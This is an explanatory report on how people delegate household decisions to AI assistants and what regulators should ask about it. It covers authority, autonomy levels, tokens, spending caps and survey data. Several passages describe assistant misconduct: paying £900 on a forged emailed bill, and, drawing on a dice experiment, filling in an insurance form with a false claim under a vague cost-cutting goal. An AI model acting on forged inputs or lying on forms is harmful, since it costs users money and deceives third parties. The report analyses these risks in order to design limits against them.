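# Delegating decisions and tasks to AI assistants, and what regulators should ask about it

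## What it means to hand a decision to an AI assistant

An AI assistant is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language and can plan and carry out actions for the person using it. It may search the web, send messages, fill in forms, buy goods or manage accounts. A person delegates when they let an assistant make a choice or carry out a task they would otherwise have handled themselves. The person the assistant acts for is the principal, a term already used in law and economics for anyone who works through an agent. The company that offers the assistant to the public is the provider.

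A householder might tell an assistant to keep the household bills low, and give it access to an email account, an online account with an energy supplier and a payment card. To do this, the assistant has to read old bills, compare tariffs (the price plans that suppliers offer), judge whether a cheaper one is worth the trouble, agree to a contract and pay. The householder might have preferred to do some of these steps personally, and may not have noticed that the instruction covered them all.

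### What counts as an assistant

The definition above condenses one from a book-length study led by researchers at Google. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with what the user expects.

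"Agent" here means something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, without step-by-step direction. A calculator is not an agent in this sense, because it does its job in a predetermined way. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it has beliefs or desires. The assistant's autonomy is bounded. It can work out how to reach the user's goals, but it should not set its own. It should also respect the user's expectations, as well as the instructions. Cancelling the broadband would lower the household's bills, and the householder's request doesn't rule it out, but it would come as a surprise. Gabriel and colleagues would have the assistant check with the user before taking a step like that.

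They also define an assistant by its function, meaning what its designers intend it to do, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that moves a household to a more expensive tariff is therefore still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. If the definition required success, the system would stop being an assistant when it made a mistake, which is when people need a word for it. The definition also doesn't require an assistant to be good for its user.

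UK regulators mostly use the word "agent". In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, described AI agents as systems that people can instruct in natural language to achieve a goal autonomously, potentially across several services. Later that month, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a foresight paper called *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). *The Future of Agentic AI* distinguishes agents from assistants. According to the paper, many assistants can look things up, while an agent uses what it finds in a continuing loop of planning and acting. Its definition of "agent" is also broader in one respect than Gabriel and colleagues' definition of "assistant", because it includes recommender systems and other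 software that nobody talks to.

By the autumn, the distinction between "agent" and "assistant" had weakened. The page for the DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), refers to "personal AI agents". On 24 November, the CMA (2026) used "personal AI agent" and "personal AI assistant" interchangeably in its response to the UK launch of Muse, Meta's agent for consumers. The two terms now mean the same thing when they describe a product that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them for one person.

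### Gathering, ranking, choosing and acting

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegating means assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into pieces. It also distinguishes fine-grained requests from coarse ones. A householder who tells an assistant to "download the March bill" is making a fine-grained request. "Keep the bills low" is coarse, so the assistant has to break it down and settle questions the householder never listed. *Agentic AI and consumers* describes the change as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes".

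A person seeking an outcome can hand over four kinds of work: gathering information, ranking options, choosing one, and acting on the choice. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a restaurant table for the evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, location and time, checks the calendar, and searches the web. It offers suitable options, asks which the user prefers, and fills in the restaurant's web form to book the table. The user has handed over the gathering, filtering and booking, but kept the choice.

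Arranging the household's energy contract involves the same four steps. Suppose 60 tariffs are available. Gathering means working out from past bills how much energy the household uses, and collecting the terms of all 60 tariffs. Ranking means putting the tariffs in order and showing, say, the top three. Choosing means settling on one. Acting means signing up, leaving the old supplier and paying.

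A person can delegate gathering options, ranking them, choosing one or acting on the choice without delegating the other steps. A price comparison website gathers and ranks offers but leaves the choice and the purchase to the visitor. A bank's standing order only makes payments the customer has already decided on. Someone who tells an assistant "put me on the tariff my sister has" has already chosen the tariff and leaves the assistant to make the switch.

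Ranking requires a judgment about preferences, though it looks like the most clerical of the four. The word "low" does not settle whether to compare tariffs by their cost over the first year or over three, or whether a fixed price is worth a small premium to a household that dreads a winter bill. Tomašev and colleagues use "subjectivity" for the extent to which success at a task depends on preference rather than fact. The tariffs can't be ranked without these preferences, so if the householder hasn't specified them, the assistant chooses them when it ranks the list.

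Assistants also combine the four, which the DRCF calls "action bundling". An agent might pull personal data from several sources, compare products, accept terms, start a payment and send the confirmations almost at once, without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision. The householder sees only a message that the energy supplier has changed.

### Formal and real authority

A person can keep the right to choose and still lose most control over what gets chosen. The standard account of how this happens is Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model of a firm, a subordinate proposes projects to a boss who has formal authority. At least one possible project is bad enough that nobody would pick blindly.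 A boss who has studied the projects picks the best one. Otherwise, the boss does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess or do nothing, as long as their interests overlap enough. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could overrule the proposal at any time.

The model is simple enough to apply here. Let *E* be the probability that the householder learns enough about the tariffs to pick one unaided, and *e* the probability that the assistant finds one to recommend. The householder has real authority with probability *E*, and the assistant with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, which are invented values, the householder has real authority 10 per cent of the time and the assistant 81 per cent of the time. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither finds a tariff and nothing changes. The householder presses the button whenever the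 tariff changes, including when the assistant has real authority.

So real authority can move at the ranking stage, before the assistant has chosen or done anything. The householder sees only three of the 60 tariffs, in ranked order. They can refuse all three, so they still control whether to switch, but they have very little control over which tariff they could switch to. The DRCF describes the same shift across a whole market and calls it "choice outsourcing". As people leave searching and comparing to assistants, the assistants also take over judging quality, and firms may end up competing for the assistants' recommendations instead of offering the best product or price.

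A householder who gives up real authority to the assistant can still come out well ahead. Aghion and Tirole add a third quantity, α, for how far the two parties' interests coincide. It is the probability that the option the subordinate proposes is also the one the boss would have wanted. If α is 0.8, another invented value, and the benefit of the right tariff is *B*, the householder can expect 0.1*B* + (0.81 × 0.8)*B*, or about 0.75*B*, leaving effort aside. Without the assistant, a householder equally likely to read the tariffs can expect only 0.1*B*. The gain depends on α, though, and a householder who never reads the tariffs is badly placed to estimate it.

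### Levels of autonomy

The DRCF's foresight paper sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy. The household's bills could go to a system at any of them.

| Level | What the system does | The household's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to the request of the moment, with no initiative, memory or outside action | The householder pastes in two tariffs and asks which costs less |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search, proposes next moves and leaves their execution to the user | It searches the market and suggests three tariffs; the householder signs up for one |
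| Operator | Handles a bounded piece of work from start to finish once the user authorises it, then reports back | The householder says "switch to this one"; it completes the forms, sends the meter reading and confirms |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and seeks approval for high-impact decisions | It watches prices all year and switches when a cheaper tariff appears, but asks before a two-year contract |
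| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | It runs all the household's contracts from a budget and revises its own way of picking suppliers |

The name of the second level is confusing because Gabriel and colleagues use "assistant" more broadly. In their sense, an AI assistant can work at any level from the second upwards.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and regarded the two highest levels as still largely theoretical. Its member regulators were already considering higher levels of autonomy. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, from the same month, describes an imaginary service, close to the collaborator level, that looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, switches providers within limits the user has set, and alerts the user before high-impact or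 irreversible decisions. The level of autonomy is now partly a setting that the user picks, and by November the CMA was advising people who sign up for Muse or similar products to check how much the agent can do without asking, and reminding them that they can start with the most limited mode.

The levels mainly describe who starts the work and who carries it out, so they are a poor guide to who actually decides. At the assistant level, the householder signs every contract personally but may still accept the first option on the list every time. A householder who spends an evening comparing tariffs and then tells an operator which one to sign has delegated more of the action than the first householder, but less of the decision.

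### Scope

Scope is how much a person delegates: which decisions, with what stakes, for how long and with what access. It measures the size of the mandate, which is the set of actions the assistant has authority to take, with its limits on money, time, data and subject.

Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that help measure this. Criticality is the severity of the consequences if the task goes wrong. A poor tariff costs a few pounds a month, and a lapsed home insurance policy can cost rather more. Duration can run from an instant to weeks, and an instruction such as "keep the bills low" has no end date. The CMA draws the same distinction when it advises consumers to check whether a permission covers a one-off task or is ongoing. Resource requirements include the tools and data the assistant needs, and constraints are the limits it must work within.

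People tend to underestimate how much access they give an assistant. The householder gave the assistant access to the email account so that it could find energy bills, but the same inbox probably also holds medical letters and links that reset passwords for other accounts. A fair statement of scope therefore has to describe both the task and the wider access.

The scope of a delegated decision can also grow while the assistant's permissions stay the same. If a household lets an assistant choose its electricity tariff and then starts charging an electric car at home, the assistant's choices affect a larger bill.

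### Undoing an action and taking the decision back

People ask whether delegation is reversible as if that were one question. It covers two, and the answers can differ.

Reversal means undoing an action the assistant has already taken, or restoring the person to the position they were in before it. If the household's old tariff has closed to new customers, the household cannot return to it, but a refund of the difference would leave the householder no worse off. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Drafting an email is easy to undo, but sending it to someone outside, deleting a database or executing a financial trade is not.

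Revocation means ending or narrowing the assistant's mandate so that the person again makes some or all of the future decisions. The householder might take back the payment card but leave the email access in place. Revocation doesn't undo decisions already made, such as last month's contract.

Suppose the assistant picks a tariff with cheap electricity at night and expensive electricity by day for a household where everyone is at home all day. The householder notices within a month, and the supplier cancels the contract and refunds the difference, so the decision is fully reversed. But suppose also that the assistant has picked every tariff for six years. The householder no longer knows how much electricity the household uses, what a standing charge is, or where to compare offers. Switching the assistant off takes a minute but doesn't restore this knowledge. The householder has always had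 the formal authority to choose a tariff, but the real authority will go to another assistant or to the first supplier that calls.

Now suppose a different householder still compares tariffs every spring because they enjoy it. A forged bill arrives by email, and the assistant pays £900 to a fraudster, who empties the receiving account within the hour. That evening the householder removes the card and shuts the assistant down, and from the next morning they manage the household's bills perfectly well themselves. Revocation has worked in every sense, but it does not bring back the money.

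*Agentic AI and consumers* describes an imaginary service that alerts the user before high-impact or irreversible decisions. Such an alert might have caught the £900 payment, provided the system did not mistake the forged bill for a routine one. It would not have helped the household with the wrong tariff, because every switch in those six years was too small and easy to cancel to trigger an alert.

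## How much people delegate, and why wider use increases it

The number of decisions people delegate to assistants is the product of three quantities: how many people use an assistant, how many decisions each of them faces that an assistant could handle, and what share of those decisions they delegate. In a hypothetical example, 10 million users who each face five such decisions a week and delegate 10 per cent of them delegate 5 million decisions a week. If the number of users doubles to 20 million, and each now faces eight such decisions a week and delegates 20 per cent of them, the total rises to 32 million, which is 6.4 times as many.

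The average share of decisions that users delegate can also fall while the total number grows, so the average alone can wrongly suggest that delegation is declining. Suppose 10 million enthusiasts each make five decisions a week and delegate 20 per cent of them. If 10 million new users, who are more cautious, make as many decisions but delegate only 5 per cent, the average share drops from 20 to 12.5 per cent, while the total rises from 10 million delegated decisions a week to 12.5 million.

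The count isn't weighted by stakes, so choosing a film counts as much as choosing an insurance policy. It also has to count decisions rather than instructions, because a single instruction such as "Keep the bills low" could lead to a dozen decisions in a year.

### When delegating is worth the trouble

Whether a person delegates a given kind of decision depends partly on a comparison of costs. Deciding takes time and effort. Delegating has costs too, since the person has to set the assistant up, check what it does and bear the losses when it gets something wrong. A person gains by delegating when:

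*cost of deciding > cost of checking + expected loss from errors + (set-up cost ÷ number of decisions)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that each household decision costs the householder £6 in time and bother. Delegating it to an assistant means spending £0.60 on checking the work. The assistant also makes a bad mistake, costing £40, one time in 50, which adds an expected loss of £0.80 per decision. Setting the assistant up takes an evening, which the householder values at £30. With 12 decisions in a year, delegating costs £0.60 + £0.80 + £30/12, or £3.90 each, and saves £2.10 each time. With only three, the set-up cost alone is £10 each and the total is £11.40, so the householder does better to decide personally. Delegating becomes worthwhile at the seventh decision.

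Delegating more often helps only by spreading the set-up cost over more decisions. If a mistake costs £400 instead of £40, the expected loss per decision is £8, more than the £6 the householder would save, so delegating loses money on average however many decisions there are. Strictly, the expected loss is the cost of the assistant's mistakes minus the cost of those the householder would have made alone. An assistant that makes mistakes less often than its user therefore reduces the total loss.

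In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) studied the strategies people use to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier, such as adopting a rule, flipping a coin or asking someone else. They judged each strategy by the burden of deciding and the mistakes that result. A rule such as "never borrow money" takes thought in advance but very little afterwards, and the early effort can be worthwhile if it is far smaller than the effort of making all the separate decisions the rule replaces. Delegation usually takes little thought beforehand and passes the burden to whoever makes the decision.

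A knowledgeable friend's patience limits how often one can ask for help. An assistant removes most of this limit, which is one reason to expect people to delegate small decisions that they would never have taken to a friend. However, in a later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein adds that the work of a delegated decision may fall on the person's own future self. For example, a householder may later have to untangle a bad contract.

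The burden of deciding includes more than the time it takes. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people facing very high stakes may try to escape the burden of choosing or the responsibility for it. A householder who dreads paperwork might pay £20 to avoid an hour of it. Other people think they ought to face a decision themselves even when another method would produce a better result. Deciding is no burden for a householder who enjoys comparing tariffs every spring.

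### Why one general assistant changes the sum

Few households make 12 energy decisions in a year. The householder who makes three would not set up an assistant just for energy, and the same may be true of insurance, travel and refunds. The table uses the invented figures above to compare four separate assistants, each with a £30 set-up cost, with one assistant that handles everything.

| Kind of decision | Decisions a year | Cost of each with a separate assistant | Cost of each with one shared assistant |
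|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3 | £11.40 | £3.90 |
| Insurance | 2 | £16.40 | £3.90 |
| Travel | 4 | £8.90 | £3.90 |
| Refunds and returns | 3 | £11.40 | £3.90 |

Deciding personally costs £6, so the householder would delegate all 12 decisions to the shared assistant but none to separate ones, even though the shared assistant is no better at any of the tasks.

After that, adding another kind of decision takes little extra effort. Each delegated decision saves £4.60 before set-up costs, so if connecting one more account takes £3 worth of effort, delegating a single decision a year justifies it. This would explain why consumers hand over control "one key at a time", as Webster (2026) puts it in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*.

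Muse, the agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, shows how a provider can reduce the effort of setting up an agent. Meta promises "no learning curve" in *Introducing Muse* (2026). People can message Muse in WhatsApp as they would a friend, and it sends emails, books travel, fills in forms, shops and tries to lower bills. It remembers details a person mentioned once, so the second task needs less explanation than the first. The basic version is free, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists the two subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta also expects people to give Muse more access. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, said in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* that users "just have to get more and more comfortable" with doing so.

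More users can also make delegation easier for everyone, because they give businesses a reason to build services that work well with assistants. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how people's agents deal with businesses' agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If shops adopt it, assistants should make fewer mistakes at the checkout, including for long-time users. The standard is still in development, though, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption. Some businesses are resisting. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported.

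### How many people have started

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investment analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov reports that Meta had to ask its payments partner, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week. By 9 November the total had passed 11 million (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). Growth had therefore slowed from an average of more than 1.5 million new users a week in the first six weeks to probably less than half that.

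Meta then launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, and UK regulators responded by warning firms and consumers. *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) describes it as the first agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the country. Muse can renew car insurance and chase refunds for British users. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) lists Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet as partners.

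These are large numbers for a product less than three months old, but they come from Meta, and they mostly measure the first of the three quantities. Someone who sets up Muse, asks it for a recipe and never uses it again counts as a user. Meta has not said how many decisions its users delegate, or what share of their shopping goes through Muse. Eleven million people is less than 3 per cent of the population of the United States and Canada. People who try a new agent in its first weeks are probably keener to delegate than other people.

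### Willingness to let AI pay

In November 2026, Gibson's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* reported that 69 per cent of consumers surveyed by Signicat, a Norwegian digital-identity company, were uncomfortable with letting AI make purchases for them, although 65 per cent welcomed its help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms. According to *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, the survey covered 4,050 adult account holders in nine European countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year. Of these, 19 per cent would trust AI with low-value purchases and 8 per cent with high-value ones. Final approval of payments mattered to 39 per cent, and 32 per cent wanted to be able to interrupt or override the AI.

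American surveys show a similar gap. SEON, a fraud-prevention company, surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 68 per cent used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, 2026). Discomfort ranged from 34 per cent among millennials to 65 per cent among baby boomers. Earlier in the year, Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, surveyed 2,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that 61.5 per cent had used AI to find products, but 55 per cent were not comfortable with agents buying for them (Digital Transactions, *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments*, 2026).

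In Visa's index of digital shopping (2026), 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment details. Nearly half of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. People are much more guarded about payment than about search, even though an assistant can already gain real authority when it ranks the products.

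The answers depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports another Visa survey, of 2,065 US consumers, in which 23 per cent trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61 per cent would trust Visa to manage such transactions. Visa, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, presents this as evidence that it can close a "trust gap". Signicat, SEON and Riskified also have an interest in their results, because they sell protection against the dangers they ask about.

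TechRepublic's *Black Friday Sees Surge in AI-Assisted Shopping in UK* reports that 85 per cent of British adults who already planned to use AI for their Christmas shopping would trust it to place orders and pay automatically. This group made up 22 per cent of the adults surveyed, so those who would trust AI to do this were about 19 per cent of the full sample, the same as the share of Signicat's respondents who would trust AI with small purchases. Answers also depend on whether the question mentions approval. Only one consumer in ten trusts an agent to complete a transaction without their approval, according to an Accenture report covered by Hale (2026) in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*. Muse asks before it buys, so someone could truthfully say in a survey that they don't want AI to spend their money and still shop with Muse.

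### What people do when they use an assistant

Usage records show what people did rather than what they think they would do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed records, but they overrepresent programmers and other people at work, so they are a weak guide to household use.

For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic compared Claude Code, its programming tool, with ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. It rated each session from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decided for itself. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website leaves many choices open. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork sessions. About a third of the difference arises because people make different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they leave more to Claude even when they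 want the same kind of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

People also use Anthropic's most capable models more often in Claude Code, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That would fit the comparison of effort, since a tool that can carry on alone saves its user from supervising every step. However, people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, and the data don't track the same people across both products. People who write blog posts with a programming tool are also unusual among writers.

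Delegation has changed much less in Claude's chat service. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Use shifted slightly from automated, where the person hands Claude a task with little further input, to collaborative, where the two work on it together. Over the same months, personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total, partly because new sign-ups brought in more casual users, who asked about things like sports results and home maintenance.

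This is limited evidence against the idea that people delegate a larger share each month. Three months is a short time, and programming work was moving from the chat service to Claude Code, which took some of the most heavily delegated tasks out of the sample. On Anthropic's separate measure of autonomy, users of the chat service left slightly more to Claude than before. The average could also have stayed flat because cautious newcomers offset established users who were delegating more.

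The figures for established users don't support that last explanation, though. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it to work alone. They went back and forth with it more, and their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. They may have learned from experience that collaboration works better. Or they may have been different from the start, since early users were often technical and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

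A survey in the June report suggests the opposite. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude, and those who automated more also thought AI could do more of their work. People who hand over whole tasks may learn what an assistant can do and then hand over more. But people who already believe in AI may be more willing to delegate, and Anthropic accepts that either explanation is possible. The respondents were far from typical of the public. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematical jobs, against 4 per cent of employed Americans, and only 12 per cent were women.

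The case that wider use increases the total amount of delegation is stronger than the case that it increases the share of decisions each person delegates. The number of people with a capable assistant is clearly growing, and people who have a general assistant can easily delegate more kinds of decisions to it. But nobody has yet published records that follow ordinary households for long enough to show how much they do this.

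### How consistent the assistants are

The remaining drawbacks of delegating, checking and errors, depend on whether an assistant gets the same kind of task right every time. A householder who can't tell which answers will be wrong has to check all of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter standard, a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 counted as failure. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on that standard.

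If a model that is right 97 per cent of the time made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models do much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. An assistant that has handled a recurring task well several times will therefore probably do so again, but one that has made a mistake may repeat it. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, and an assistant that misreads the chart on a household's energy bill in March could well misread April's too.

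The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People who attempted the original question in each family got 91 per cent right, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single try. But the models had no tools and only had to give one answer at a time, whereas switching energy supplier takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

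Even a small error rate adds up over a year of delegated decisions. In the invented example, the assistant makes a £40 mistake one time in 50, so a householder who delegates 12 decisions in a year has about a one in five chance of at least one such mistake. Dropping the checks would save £0.60 a decision, or £7.20 over the year, but the householder might then not learn of a mistake until the bill arrived.

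## How authority is given to an assistant and limited

Before an assistant can act on a request such as "keep the household bills low", someone has to decide what the request covers, connect the assistant to the right accounts, issue credentials that those accounts will accept, and set limits. The result is the assistant's mandate. The householder decides some of its terms. Others come from the provider's default settings, the permissions that the energy supplier and the bank offer, and the assistant's interpretation of the request.

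### Interpreting the goal

The first step is to turn the request into terms specific enough for the assistant to follow. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, compare this to a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a machine can run. They sort the terms into four groups: what the person is asking for, what evidence the assistant may rely on, what method it may use, and what authority it has.

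In one worked example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. The agent must establish which trip the employee means and when the traveller must now arrive. It may rely on the current travel policy, but not an outdated one, and on flight listings less than 15 minutes old. It must check the policy before it searches for flights. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than a set amount.

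The household's request needs the same treatment. The householder and the assistant have to agree, for instance, whether "bills" includes insurance. The assistant should take prices from suppliers' current lists and save a copy of the old contract before leaving it. It might have authority to switch without asking only if the new contract has no exit fee. Writing this down exposes the ambiguity but, as Armesto and Kolb acknowledge, doesn't remove it. If nobody has filled in the line about exit fees, the householder can notice the gap, whereas an assistant working from the original request would guess.

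The instruction "keep the bills low" has no end date, so it creates a standing mandate, which Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, treats as authority that lasts over time and that the principal can revoke. The assistant then also has to decide when to act at all, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. For example, an assistant that checks prices every day might find a tariff that would save £4 a year. The assistant can't tell from the instruction whether to switch, mention the tariff or do nothing. The householder could settle this by setting a minimum saving, such as £40 a year.

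### Vague goals and dishonesty

Sometimes a vague goal suits the person who sets it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled dice and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

Other participants delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some had to give it explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a three, and about 75 per cent of them were honest. Others only set a goal, using a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and between 12 and 16 per cent of them were honest. The program didn't force anyone to cheat, since they could have turned the dial to accuracy, but it let them cheat without writing down a lie.

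The sums were small and only the experimenters lost money, so we can't use these rates to estimate how many householders would deceive an insurer. The difference between the groups matters more, because everyone had the same task and the same incentive. A householder who tells an assistant to "get the car insurance as cheap as you can" may end up with an application form that falsely says the car is kept in a garage. The householder didn't ask for the lie and may prefer not to read the form.

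Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues also tested instructions meant to stop language models from cheating. An explicit ban in the user's request worked better than general reminders about ethics. The models they tested are now old, but a ban takes only one line to write, for example "give only true answers on application forms."

### Passwords and tokens

The assistant now needs access to the energy account. The householder could share the password. The assistant then logs in as the householder, and the supplier has no reliable way to tell them apart. The assistant can read the bills, but it can also change the address, sign a new contract or lock the householder out. This access lasts until the householder changes the password. If the householder has used the same password elsewhere, they have shared access to those accounts too.

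A token avoids most of these problems. Many online services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth, which works roughly as follows:

1. The assistant sends the householder to the supplier's own login page, so it never learns the password.
2. The supplier lists the permissions that the assistant wants, such as viewing bills.
3. The householder agrees, and the supplier issues a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and usually expires.
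4. The assistant presents the token with each request. The supplier checks that it is still valid and that it covers the action.

The householder can cancel this token without changing the password or affecting other services. The supplier can also tell from its records which actions the assistant took and which the householder took.

A token's protection depends on the permissions available. If the supplier offers only "manage my account", the token is almost as powerful as the password. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to specify operations as well as accounts, so that an agent could, for example, read certain rows of a database but change nothing. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, similarly argues that a consumer's permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send emails from it. Vogel heads EqualAI, an organisation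 that promotes AI governance.

An expiry date can also give a false idea of how long access lasts. Many services let an app renew an expired token without asking the person again, so an app with a one-hour token may keep its access for years. The householder needs an end date for the whole arrangement, including renewals.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that how long a permission lasts should depend on the stakes. An agent could hold a standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would receive permission only when needed, for that task alone, and sometimes only after a person approves. The household's assistant might have standing permission to view tariffs but need a new token for each payment.

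Some researchers think ordinary tokens are inadequate for agents because a provider can copy or retire an agent within seconds. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose giving each agent a cryptographic identity and linking that identity to a responsible person through an authorisation that expires. A service could then reject an agent that used a permission it never had, exceeded its budget or continued after its authorisation expired. They designed the scheme for open networks where strangers' agents trade without a trusted intermediary. An energy supplier that accepts assistants and already knows its customer has less need of it.

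### Limits on money, time and subject

Credentials determine what the assistant can do. Its mandate should usually be narrower than that, and the householder can narrow it in several ways. The figures here are invented.

| Limit | The householder's term | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £50 a purchase and £150 a month | The bank declines any payment above either figure |
| Time | Until 31 March | The card and the tokens stop working on that date |
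| Subject | Energy and broadband only | The bank may be able to block some kinds of merchant; the assistant has to judge the rest |
| Data | Emails from suppliers only | Usually the assistant alone, because email permissions tend to cover the whole inbox |
| Action | Compare and draft freely, but ask before signing for more than a year | The supplier, if it has separate permissions for viewing and signing; otherwise the assistant |

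The right-hand column matters more than people might expect. A £50 spending limit written in the householder's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them, whereas the same limit set on the card by the bank holds even when the model misreads the instructions or accepts a forged bill. With the card limit, the householder who lost £900 to a fraudster would have kept the money. The drawback is that the bank would also decline a genuine winter bill of £120, which the householder would have to pay personally.

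Banks check the amount of a payment and the merchant, but they can't tell whether the householder wanted a three-year broadband contract. Limits on which subjects an assistant may handle and what actions it may take therefore rely much more on the assistant's judgment than limits on amounts and merchants do.

The monthly total is there because ten purchases of £45 would each be under the £50 limit but together cost £450. Armesto and Kolb make the more general point that permissions can be acceptable separately but not in combination. An employer may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. In the household, an assistant might reasonably have authority to update contact details and to renew contracts. But if it can do both without asking, it could send the renewal notices to an address that nobody reads.

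### What a spending cap achieves

Economists have studied when a limit like this is the best way to control someone who knows more than you do. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) considers a principal who cannot reward or punish the agent according to results and can only decide which choices to permit. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) works out more generally which choices to permit and when a simple cap or floor is enough.

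A standard example shows how a cap works. Let *r* be the right amount for a householder to spend on some purchase, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for £100, *r* = 0.6 means £60 is right. Only the assistant knows *r*, but it prefers to spend *r* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The bias might come from a provider's commission, or from a tendency to choose better products than the household needs. The householder's loss is the square of the error, so overspending by £20 is four times as bad as overspending by £10.

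Without a cap, the assistant always spends *b* too much, and the loss is *b*². With a cap *c*, it spends *r* + *b* when that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The cap therefore has no effect when *r* is below *c* − *b*, which happens with probability *c* − *b*. Above that point the loss is (*c* − *r*)². Adding the two parts gives the expected loss:

*L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] ÷ 3*

As the cap rises, this loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The best cap makes this rate zero, so *c* = 1 − *b* and the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

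With a bias of £10, the best cap is £90. It takes effect whenever the right amount is above £80. The right amounts between £80 and £100 average £90, so £90 is the best single figure for them. If the right amount is £85, the assistant spends £90 instead of £95. If it is £100, the assistant spends £10 too little, which is the same size of error as the £10 overspend without a cap.

The householder's alternative to delegating is to fix the amount in advance. Knowing nothing about *r*, they would choose one half, and the expected loss would be 1/12.

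| Bias, *b* | Best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss if the person fixes one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
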